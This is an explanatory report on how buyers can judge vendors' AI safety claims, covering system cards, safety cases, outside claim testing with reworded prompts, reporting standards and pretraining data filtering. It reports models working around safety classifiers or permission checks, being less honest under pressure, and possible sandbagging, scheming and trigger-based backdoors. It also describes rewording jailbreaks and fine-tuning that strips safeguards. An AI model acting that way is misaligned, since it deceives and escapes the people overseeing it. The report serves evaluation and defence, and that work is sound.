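# Evidence standards for vendor claims about the safety of AI models

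## The safety claims vendors make and the evidence behind them

A safety claim is a vendor's statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) model, its training data or its safeguards have some property that limits harm. (A safeguard is anything that prevents or limits harmful use or behaviour.) Vendors make these claims in sales documents, contracts and the technical reports they publish with new models. A buyer who rents access to a model over the internet cannot see its training data or inner workings, and so has to judge the claims by whatever evidence the vendor offers.

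A sales document might say "We removed harmful data," "We red-teamed the model," and "The model is safe for your use." The vendor would need quite different evidence for each claim, even though they look like the same assurance.

To support the claim about data, the vendor needs documents showing what it counted as harmful, how it searched, how much it found and how much it probably missed. Red-teaming is an organised search for a system's weaknesses, often by people who play the attacker. A vendor can truthfully say "We red-teamed the model" even if the testers broke it within an hour, so the buyer needs to know what they found and what the vendor did about it. "Safe for your use" is even harder to support because many of the relevant facts concern the buyer, such as who will use the model, what it can access and what harm a mistake would do. If a hospital and a toy shop bought the same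 model, the claim could be true for only one of them.

### Four kinds of claim

Most safety claims concern the data, the process the vendor followed, the model's behaviour, or the risk of harm. The AI developer Anthropic makes all four kinds of claim in its *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and known limits.

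A claim about data is a claim about what went into the model or stayed out of it, such as "the training set contains no patient records". A description of how the data was cleaned doesn't show how clean it ended up. Anthropic, for example, writes that it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", which means it removed repeated documents and sorted documents by category. The card's section on training data gives no figure for how much unwanted material remained afterwards. "We removed harmful data" has the same weakness, since it would be true even if the vendor had removed only a tenth of it.

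A process claim describes the vendor's own conduct, such as "outside experts tested the model before release." Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations itself and that it also engaged external evaluators, who tested different iterations of the model. Dated records and the testers' own reports would be enough to support such a claim. Problems arise when a vendor uses process claims to argue that a system is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form of this argument: the system follows our safety framework, no system that follows the framework poses unacceptable risk, so this system doesn't either. The argument is logically valid, but it depends on the second premise, and proof that the vendor followed its framework does not support that premise.

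Behavioural claims describe what the model does when someone runs it. Examples include "The model refuses to help with weapons" and Anthropic's report that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. An outsider with access to the model can often check such a claim by sending the model text and judging the reply. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) judged 29 of the 56 safety claims they found in two system cards testable in this way.

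The remaining claims are about risk, for example "this model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a vendor who makes such a claim has to go beyond what the model did in tests and estimate what will happen in the world. Anthropic's card reports that in an automated audit, Mythos 5.1 showed less misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what people intend) than its predecessor Mythos 5, though slightly more than another Anthropic model, Opus 5. Yet Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating could rise even though measured behaviour had improved since Mythos 5, because a risk rating depends partly on how far the company trusts its own tests.

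### From training data to the buyer

Buyers need to know roughly how developers make a model to understand what a safety claim covers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages. A developer first collects and cleans data, and does most of the filtering for harmful content at this stage. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning trains the model further on narrower data to make it better at a particular job or safer to use. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Developers alternate between these later steps and testing until the model meets their specifications.

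When a vendor refers to "the training data", it may mean only the pretraining data. Fine-tuning also uses data, some of it generated by other models, and a filter the developer applied to web pages before pretraining does not screen examples added later. The buyer should ask which stages the claim covers.

The model is also only part of what the buyer gets. Bengio and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing, whereas GPT-5 is a model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common comparison of the model to an engine, which can't go anywhere until someone builds a car around it. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as training that makes it refuse certain requests, while others are added around it, such as filters on inputs and outputs or staff who monitor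 use.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output. Anthropic sells them as two products because their safeguards differ. Fable 5.1 is on general sale and blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted customers can get Mythos 5.1 with fewer blocks. Anthropic also found that the model handled harmful requests better on its own website, claude.ai, where the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text) includes safety instructions. A company that builds a product on the same model without those instructions has no reason to expect the same result.

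Buyers often get a model through a reseller, which passes on access to it, or an integrator, which builds it into a larger piece of software. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the director of the Office of Management and Budget, instructed US federal agencies on how to buy language models. His memorandum deals with truthfulness and political neutrality rather than safety in general, but it covers the same market. He warned agencies that more information is generally available from sources closer to the original developer. What a reseller can supply depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate, and repeating the developer's claim adds no evidence for it. Agencies that want more than the minimum documentation can also ask a seller that didn't develop the model to disclose any filters, system prompts or fine-tuning of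 its own. Those changes can make the developer's test results a poor guide to the product being sold.

Buyers are more likely to see a system card than any other safety document, and the contents of system cards vary a lot. Sidhpurwala and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their leading models and that Meta has 22 system cards, mostly on the ranking systems behind Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft puts similar material in its Transparency Notes, and Google favours model cards, which concentrate on the model itself. Because there is no standard format, buyers often can't compare two vendors line by line.

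A safety case is a more demanding format, a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it in a stated setting. Lee and colleagues break it into a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is a true-or-false statement, for instance that a model cannot carry out some harmful task. The evidence might be the results of trials in which experts tried to make it do so. In the argument, the author explains why the model's failure in those trials is good reason to think it would fail elsewhere. A developer can leave this explanation out of a system card but has to include it in a safety case, where critics can challenge it. Developers took the idea from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), adoption is still limited and experts dispute how well it suits general-purpose AI. One reason for doubt is that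 aircraft engineers work from a specification of what each part should do, while AI developers find out much of what a model can do only after they have trained it.

### Evidence about data and evidence about behaviour

Data-level assurance is evidence about where a model's training data came from, what the developer removed from it and how well the removal worked. It helps a buyer work out what the model could have learned. Behavioural validation is evidence that testers gather by running the model and judging its responses or actions. It shows what the model does under the conditions they tried.

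A model's refusal to answer dangerous requests doesn't show that it lacks dangerous knowledge. If a model refuses every request for help with making a poison, the developer may have kept the relevant chemistry out of the training data, or may have included it and later taught the model to refuse. A tester who sees only the refusals can't tell which happened. This matters because in the second case, anyone who gets past the refusals can still get the information.

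Backdoors are harder to test for. A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in the user's request. Testers who never use the phrase will see a well-behaved model, so even honestly reported results from a million ordinary prompts cannot rule out a backdoor.

Developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training, so even a buyer with a complete list of the training documents couldn't use it to predict how the model will respond to a distressed or cunning customer. Vendors should therefore support claims about data with data-level assurance and claims about behaviour with behavioural validation. Claims about risk usually need both, along with facts about where and how the buyer plans to use the model.

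### Five tests of good evidence

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and similar structured arguments. Red-team results, stress tests and audit records were common, but many of the safety cases did not state how independent the evidence was, how much it covered, how recent it was or whether anyone could reproduce it. A buyer can ask about similar qualities. Good evidence is specific and current, applies to the version on sale, can be checked by someone else, and could have turned out unfavorable to the vendor.

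Evidence is specific when the vendor states what it measured, under what conditions, and how often the model failed. A vendor that says only that its model was "extensively tested" gives none of these details. Anthropic is more specific when it reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (a completion is one output of the model). But the figure comes from monitoring use inside Anthropic, and a customer with different users and tools might see a different rate.

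The evidence should also come from the version the buyer will get. Developers save copies of a model at many points in training, and some of the copies they test have no safeguards. Anthropic states that its results come from the final copies unless it specifies otherwise, and it labels which of the two products it evaluated. This label matters because Anthropic ran its standard tests of harmful requests on Mythos 5.1, while most customers will be using Fable 5.1.

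A test doesn't support a safety claim if a model would pass it whatever its faults. If a developer trains a model to refuse a list of crude requests and then tests it on the same list, the score is predictable. Published poor results are a good sign because they show that a model could fail at least some of the vendor's tests. Anthropic, for example, reported that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's recent models. A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities can also be weak evidence. In an evaluation of running influence campaigns, a variant of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in a range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people and partly because the evaluation appeared saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between models.

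Outsiders can check a result only if they have enough detail to repeat the test or enough access to examine the vendor's work. Outside audits differ widely in how much access they involve, and published material often falls short of what is needed. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites an analysis by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development of 20 organisations that took part in a voluntary reporting scheme. Few disclosed their full methods, and few checked systematically whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice.

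Evidence also goes out of date, sometimes without the buyer noticing. Lee and colleagues point out that a company that builds on another firm's model may not control when that firm updates it, and an update can invalidate the earlier tests. Vendors also revise their safety documents. On June 25, 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary in its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had listed the alignment risk as "low" although the rating in the detailed section was "very low". In September it rated the risk for the successor models as "low". A buyer who compared the uncorrected June summary with the September one would have seen the same rating in both and missed that Anthropic had become more worried.

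## Turning a published claim into a test

Moshood and colleagues at Oregon State University devised LEST, a repeatable way to check the claims in a system card. The name is short for "LLM Evaluation through Specification-driven Testing", where LLM means large language model. They treat each claim as a specification, as a software tester treats a description of what a program should do, and look for cases where the model breaks it. They tried the method on the system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

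### From 56 claims to six counterexamples

To identify claims, the researchers first used software to find the parts of each card that dealt with mental health and self-harm, violent or otherwise harmful content, and fairness and bias, and to extract 178 candidate statements from them. Three researchers then read every statement. They kept 56 as claims that the model has some property or behaves in some way, and discarded plans for the future, sample prompts and descriptions of how a test worked.

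The three researchers then picked out the 29 claims that an outsider could test by prompting the model, and took 97 prompts to test them with from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of 440 unsafe requests. At least two of the researchers had to agree that a prompt tested the behaviour in the claim, because a prompt on the same broad topic might not. Only 17 of the 29 claims had even one suitable prompt, so a vendor could score well on these prompts even though they don't test the other 12 claims.

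The researchers also had to define failure, and they chose cases where a model refused a harmful request but complied with a reworded version. Such cases are evidence only against claims that the model refuses. One published claim was that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", and a model that complied would confirm it. The researchers judged refusal to be the right measure for 11 claims, and had prompts for nine of them.

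| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety claims found | 31 | 25 |
| Testable by prompting | 20 | 9 |
| Testable by looking for refusals | 8 | 3 |
| Refusal claims with a suitable prompt | 8 | 1 |
| Refusal claims contradicted | 5 | 1 |

Claude refused 94 of the 97 original prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 93. Software then reworded the prompts, for instance by paraphrasing them or naming a different ethnic group, to produce 1,836 variants for the final test. Three judge models (AI models that decide whether another model's response counts as a failure) voted on each response. They flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original prompt but complied with a variant.

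When the researchers checked these cases by hand, they found only 19 in which the variant kept the original's harmful intent and the model had really helped. In 159 cases the rewording had lost the harmful intent, and in 94 of the 135 other cases where they checked the replies, the model hadn't complied. In a separate sample of 150 variants, 89% kept their harmful intent, compared with 28% of the flagged ones. This difference makes sense because a well-behaved model will answer a variant that has become harmless. Anyone who relies on automated failure counts should have people check a sample, and can then correct the score for the automated judges' errors.

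The 19 confirmed failures contradicted six of the nine claims. Four of the six concern how Claude handles mental health and self-harm. The researchers confirmed only one failure by Claude on that topic, so a single reply must have counted against all four. One reply about ethnic slurs contradicted a fifth claim. Six of Claude's eight confirmed failures involved violent or otherwise harmful content, but they contradicted neither of the claims about refusals on that topic. The number of contradicted claims depends so much on how a vendor words and divides its claims that it would be a poor basis for ranking vendors.

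### Does the counterexample fit the claim?

The claim behind the reply about slurs comes from Anthropic's results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a test of whether a model falls back on social stereotypes. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 abstains on questions it has enough information to answer, which makes it less informative but "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that accuracy on the answerable questions had fallen from 88% to 81% to 72% across recent versions, while Opus 4.8's bias scores stayed close to zero. When Opus 4.8 got one of these questions wrong, it almost always answered "cannot be determined".

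To test the claim, Moshood and colleagues started with a request for slurs to use against Black people, which Claude refused. In a variant, they asked what slurs will be used against Asian Americans. Claude listed some, suggesting the list might be useful for education or content moderation, and did so again in all four repeat runs. The researchers counted this as a counterexample because a list of slurs is an unfair or stereotyped output.

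The behaviour is consistent, and many people would want the model to refuse both requests, but it probably doesn't contradict what Anthropic wrote. Anthropic wrote that abstaining doesn't produce unfair outputs. It was explaining the model's wrong answers on one benchmark, not promising that Claude would never write anything offensive. The counterexample works only if the reader takes the last clause out of context and treats it as a general promise. A more direct test would be to rerun BBQ's answerable questions and check whether the wrong answers lean towards stereotypes. The rewording is also questionable, because someone who asks for slurs to use against people presumably wants to insult them, whereas a moderator might well ask which slurs to expect.

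The researchers often disagreed about this kind of decision. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.86 on whether a claim was testable but only 0.46 on whether refusal was the right measure for it. Vendors could make these decisions easier by writing more precise claims. If Anthropic had written "on BBQ, almost all of the model's wrong answers are abstentions", nobody would have tested the claim with a request for slurs.

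### The limits of testing from outside

Three of the nine claims survived, but Moshood and colleagues say only that they observed no counterexample. Their software reworded prompts without using the replies, so an attacker who studies each refusal and changes approach might succeed where it failed. They also checked by hand only the cases that the judge models had flagged, so they would have missed any harmful reply that the judge models misclassified as a refusal. They tested only two models on three topics, with prompts from one benchmark.

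*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* tested both models without a system prompt. According to the paper, Anthropic had found that the model's problems with mental health appeared mainly in this setting, and had reduced them on claude.ai by strengthening the system prompt there. The mental health failure that contradicted four claims might therefore not occur on claude.ai.

A vendor can also avoid being contradicted by claiming less. All 25 GPT-5.5 claims concerned violent or otherwise harmful content, so the researchers had no OpenAI claims about mental health or fairness to test. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared ten published model cards with AI ethics guidelines and found similar gaps, with developers rarely explaining their security or privacy measures. A method that starts from published claims can't find such gaps.

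The 27 claims that failed the testability check need evidence from inside the company. Eighteen of them describe internal behaviour or an evaluation that an outsider can't repeat. Suppose a vendor reports that a copy of the model without safeguards failed to help experts with a dangerous task. Customers can't get that copy, and testing the public product wouldn't show what the copy can do. The vendor would have to release the test material, the settings and the model's replies, or show them to a trusted outsider if publishing them is too risky. Better still, it could let the outsider repeat the test on the same copy.

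Six other claims concern one component by itself, such as a filter or a system prompt. A customer whose request fails can't tell whether the filter stopped it or the model would have refused anyway, in which case the filter may be adding nothing. To find out, the vendor can test the filter alone on labelled examples, test the model with the filter switched off, and report both results. The researchers could think of no prompt that would objectively settle the remaining three claims. If a claim can't be tested because its wording is vague, access to the vendor's records won't help until the vendor rewrites it.

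Moshood and colleagues advise developers to state safety claims in terms of observable behaviour whenever possible. This is good advice for claims about behaviour, but a vendor that published only such claims would leave out facts that buyers can't discover by prompting, such as whether the model was trained on dangerous material.

### The requirements behind the GPT-5 system card

A claim that survives testing may still not matter much if the vendor never said what the model was supposed to achieve. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) collected 74 claims from the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published in August 2025. From these they inferred 22 requirements that OpenAI seemed to want the model to meet. Because the requirements are implicit, a reader has to reconstruct them before judging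 whether the evidence is enough.

The evidence is very uneven. Of the 74 claims, 29 concern one requirement, that GPT-5 have little or no ability to help with chemical or biological weapons. Only one claim supports the requirement that GPT-5 be fair. For that claim, OpenAI gives the model's BBQ results but doesn't define fairness or say which groups it has in mind. OpenAI describes planned research on emotional dependence among users but offers no evidence about the model.

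A large number of claims doesn't guarantee that the evidence fits the requirement. About half of the evidence on chemical and biological risk concerns safeguards, and evidence of that kind can't show that the model lacks the ability to help. The mismatch could be OpenAI's fault or come from how the researchers worded the requirement. The researchers didn't interview the people who wrote the card.

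Nine of the 22 requirements are comparisons with earlier models, for example that GPT-5 should produce false information less often than its predecessors. A vendor can meet such a requirement by slightly improving on a bad model. Anthropic also uses a comparison to sum up its harmlessness results for Opus 4.8, saying that the model generally performs as well as Opus 4.7 or better. Buyers also need the failure rate to decide whether the model is good enough for their own use.

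### What a complete claim contains

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, show how much a safety case can lack even when it has a claim, an argument and evidence. Google DeepMind had published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind concluded from its tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

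The six reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly but found the claim incomplete. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses of more than $1 billion from a single incident. They also couldn't work out the system boundary, such as whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and safeguards. The deployment setting was unclear too, because "internal deployment" could mean use by a few teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

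The reviewers then disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Both were accidents, and the Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike update is still a good counterexample, because one harmful change got past ordinary controls without stealth, and a scheming model might be in a position to make such a change.

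The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The reviewers also wanted to know how long the case would remain valid and what observed behaviour would overturn it. This is urgent because some of the abilities that would undermine the case, including situational awareness, also make a model more useful, so developers are trying to improve them.

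The review may be harsh on DeepMind. Barrett and colleagues applied the standard for a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used the case to make one. They also had little contact with the company, which may hold some of the missing material. But a buyer usually has no more information than they had.

A complete claim also identifies the model version tested. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI calls the main models gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but developers who connect their software to OpenAI's service choose among dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that an outsider can't tell which dated version produced the published safety scores.

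Suppose a vendor claims, "Our model refuses requests for help with self-harm." To make this testable, the vendor would name the dated version of the model and state whether a system prompt and filters were active. It would give a result, say 490 refusals in 500 requests, and explain who wrote the requests and who judged the replies. It would argue that these requests resemble what the buyer's customers are likely to write. It would also state what result would overturn the claim, such as a refusal rate below 95% in a repeat test. A buyer could dispute any of these details, which is hard to do with the original sentence.

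### Two reporting standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turned expectations of this kind into a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A developer that follows it states what result would indicate danger, gives an example question, and reports the number of questions and the grading method. It names the exact model version and the safeguards in place, and describes its elicitation (the testers' efforts to bring out the model's full ability). It also reports the uncertainty in the scores, compares them with human performance where possible, and states what evidence would have changed its conclusion. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent party and print that party's statement. A perfect STREAM score would mean only that the developer had reported its tests well,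 because the standard doesn't cover how good the tests are.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports. No developer gave an example question, full elicitation details or concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions. For their best-reported tests, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19.

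Some of the omissions could mislead readers. On a test of solving problems in virology experiments, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's creators later ran their recommended version, in which the model must select all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

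Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM, so they were grading the companies' reports against their own standard, though they invited the companies to object. The reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and the researchers have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers test results of all kinds, most of them outside safety. Its public tool gathers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and adds four signals, which show whether someone else could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether the result is comparable with other reports. The tool flags what is missing and doesn't give grades.

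Of the results the researchers examined, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. The settings most often missing were the limit on output length and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Some of these omissions may be harmless. Moshood and colleagues, for example, left the temperature unset for GPT-5.5 because the model doesn't accept one while its reasoning mode is on. But the output limit was missing from 95.6% of results, so temperature can't explain most of the problem. The benchmarks were also poorly documented. For the median benchmark, the available records covered only 10.7% of what the researchers' scheme calls for.

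Independent confirmation was also rare. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold.

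## How training data is filtered and how well it works

A data filter is software that removes unwanted documents from the data a developer has collected, before a model is trained on it. Developers use filters to remove pornography, personal data, toxic language and, more recently, technical knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Outsiders can't test the claim "we removed harmful data" by prompting the model, so they need evidence about the filter.

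### From definition to measurement

The developer first has to define what to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) aimed to produce language models that knew little of the biology relevant to bioweapons. It used an existing collection of 24,453 scientific papers as examples of what to remove, and another 66,360 papers on general biology as examples of what to keep. A filter built on journal papers may miss the same facts in a lecture transcript or an exam question, so the researchers had a language model rewrite papers in those forms and added the results to their examples. No definition will be exact, because much of this knowledge is also useful for making vaccines.

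The next step is to screen every document with a method that takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to pick 6,178 technical terms out of the unwanted papers, then flagged any document that contained at least two of them. More than 91% of their web documents passed this screen and needed no further checks. A word list misses text that makes the same point in other words or another language, and it flags harmless text that shares the vocabulary, such as a page for nursing students.

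After a word list flags documents, a slower check can identify the harmless ones so that they are kept. The researchers trained a classifier, a small AI model that scores how likely a document is to be unwanted, and removed flagged documents that scored above a chosen threshold. Removing every document with two listed terms cut 8.42% of their web documents, or about 35 million. Using the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 cut 0.94%. The classifier can't catch unwanted documents that the word list missed, because it is only run on flagged documents.

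The developer then deletes the documents that remain flagged, or masks the unwanted passages so that the model doesn't learn to reproduce them. Deletion is simpler, but it also removes the harmless parts of a document. The developer can measure whether the filter worked only after training, ideally by comparing the model with one trained the same way but without the filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer may therefore discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may have to start again.

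### Recall and false positives

Filter recall is the share of unwanted documents that a filter catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it wrongly flags. Buyers need both figures, since a filter that deleted everything would have perfect recall.

If 0.1% of a collection of one billion documents is unwanted, a filter with 99% recall catches 990,000 of the one million unwanted documents and misses 10,000. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also removes about 50 million of the 999 million harmless documents, so only about 2% of the documents it removes are unwanted. Accuracy would be a poor measure of this filter, because a filter that removed nothing would classify 99.9% of the documents correctly.

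Reading a small sample of the cleaned data is a poor way to check the filter. In this example, about one document in 95,000 is a leftover, so someone who read 1,000 documents would almost certainly find none. They would probably also find none if the filter had missed half of the unwanted documents, because the leftovers would still be only one in 1,900. To measure recall, the vendor needs to run the filter on documents already known to be unwanted and count how many the filter catches.

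O'Brien and colleagues did this for their word list and found a recall of 98%. In two tests, only 58% and 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless documents in each test, yet it flagged only 8.42% of the web data. The tests contained many ordinary biology papers, which are much easier to confuse with the unwanted documents than a typical web page is. Most of the unwanted documents used to measure recall came from the same collection of papers as the word list or were rewrites of them, so the filter might well catch a smaller share of the unwanted pages on the open web. A buyer who gets an error rate from a vendor should therefore ask what documents it was measured on.

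### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

To test how the filter affects a model, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models had the same design and the same amount of training, so differences between them should come from the filtering. The "strong" filter used the word list alone throughout. The "weak" filter did the same for the web data but added the classifier in the final stage of training, which used more scientific text.

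The researchers measured unwanted knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology related to bioweapons. They dropped 405 of its 1,273 questions because three other models could answer them correctly from the answer options alone. They also ran a version that presents each option separately and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on either version.

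| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web documents removed | none | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed in the final stage | none | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Unwanted biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Unwanted biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (the MMLU test) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. When the options were shown, the models still scored roughly ten points above chance, which could be leftover knowledge or skill at taking multiple-choice tests. Filtering barely reduced general knowledge, and three other tests of general ability showed no sign of serious damage. The researchers acknowledge that removing so much data might have effects that standard tests don't detect. Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter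 added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

This is strong evidence that filtering caused the gap in knowledge, because the matching model trained on unfiltered data shows what the filtered model would otherwise have learned. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the model is. WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and both models were well behind others of their size and even further behind the models vendors sell.

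### Putting the knowledge back

Filtering training data is especially attractive for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can switch off the input and output filters around such a model, and can often train away its refusals with a little fine-tuning. Teaching the model knowledge that it never had should be harder.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could undo the effects of filtering. They fine-tuned their models on the same papers that had defined the filter, for 10,000 steps (a step is one update of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with existing safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Those safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps.

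Ordinary fine-tuning is more relevant to most buyers, who may want to adapt a model to their own documents. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on unrelated Wikipedia text, the models' scores on the unwanted biology didn't change. The same training quickly disabled Circuit Breaking, a method meant to scramble a finished model's processing of harmful material.

The filter gave no protection when the missing knowledge was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Adding Circuit Breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. So a filtered model with web access may be able to answer questions on a subject removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person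 who can search for the text could read it without the model's help. That is fair for simple facts, but a model that explains a difficult paper might still save the person a lot of work.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens isn't a very large amount to resist, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run would cost about $50 in computing. But the estimate assumes that the attacker already has the right documents. The collection of papers and the accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, according to their creators, and a truly dangerous collection might be harder to put together. The protection therefore comes mostly from the difficulty of finding the removed material, and is weaker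 where good material is public and easy to collect.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic tried filtering its own pretraining data for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, first compared several ways of detecting this information. They had no labelled documents, so they used language models to write harmful and harmless ones. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged documents that are harmful and has a maximum of 1. The best detector, a large model following written instructions, scored 0.96 but was too expensive to run on all the data. They instead scanned the data with a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

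The researchers then added the better detector as a second check. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones used to score the detectors. If they are right, a vendor can't rely on a good score on synthetic documents and has to train a model to see whether the filter works.

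The smaller detector was more successful when used alone. It reduced the model's accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (both ±0.4 points) and caused no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because guessing gives 25% and the model's lead over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The calculation is reasonable, but a buyer who saw only "33%" might imagine a much bigger change than 2.9 points. The unfiltered model was also not far above chance, so there was little knowledge the filter could keep it from learning.

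Chen and colleagues read samples of the flagged documents and found that they contained the harmful information. This checks for false positives, but not for harmful documents the filter missed. They don't report what share of the data they removed, and they left it to later work to test whether fine-tuning or a helpful prompt would undo the effect.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A mostly harmless document may contain a few unwanted sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove only those, using a classifier that judged each token in context. In one version, the model could read the unwanted tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, the researchers also replaced those tokens with a blank placeholder. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities,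 so they treated medicine as the unwanted subject and tried to preserve related subjects such as biology.

For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. The largest token-filtered model with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. For document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th. The difference between the two methods looks smaller on two sets of medical exam questions, where both brought the models down to around chance.

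A buyer also can't tell from the figure of 7,000 how hard the filter is to undo. To measure this, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they caught up with the unfiltered one. The model with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as a model whose medical knowledge the researchers had tried to erase after training. The model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues had found that document filtering had a much larger advantage over safeguards added later. The two teams used different models, subjects and measures of recovery, so neither team's result is a safe guide to a commercial model.

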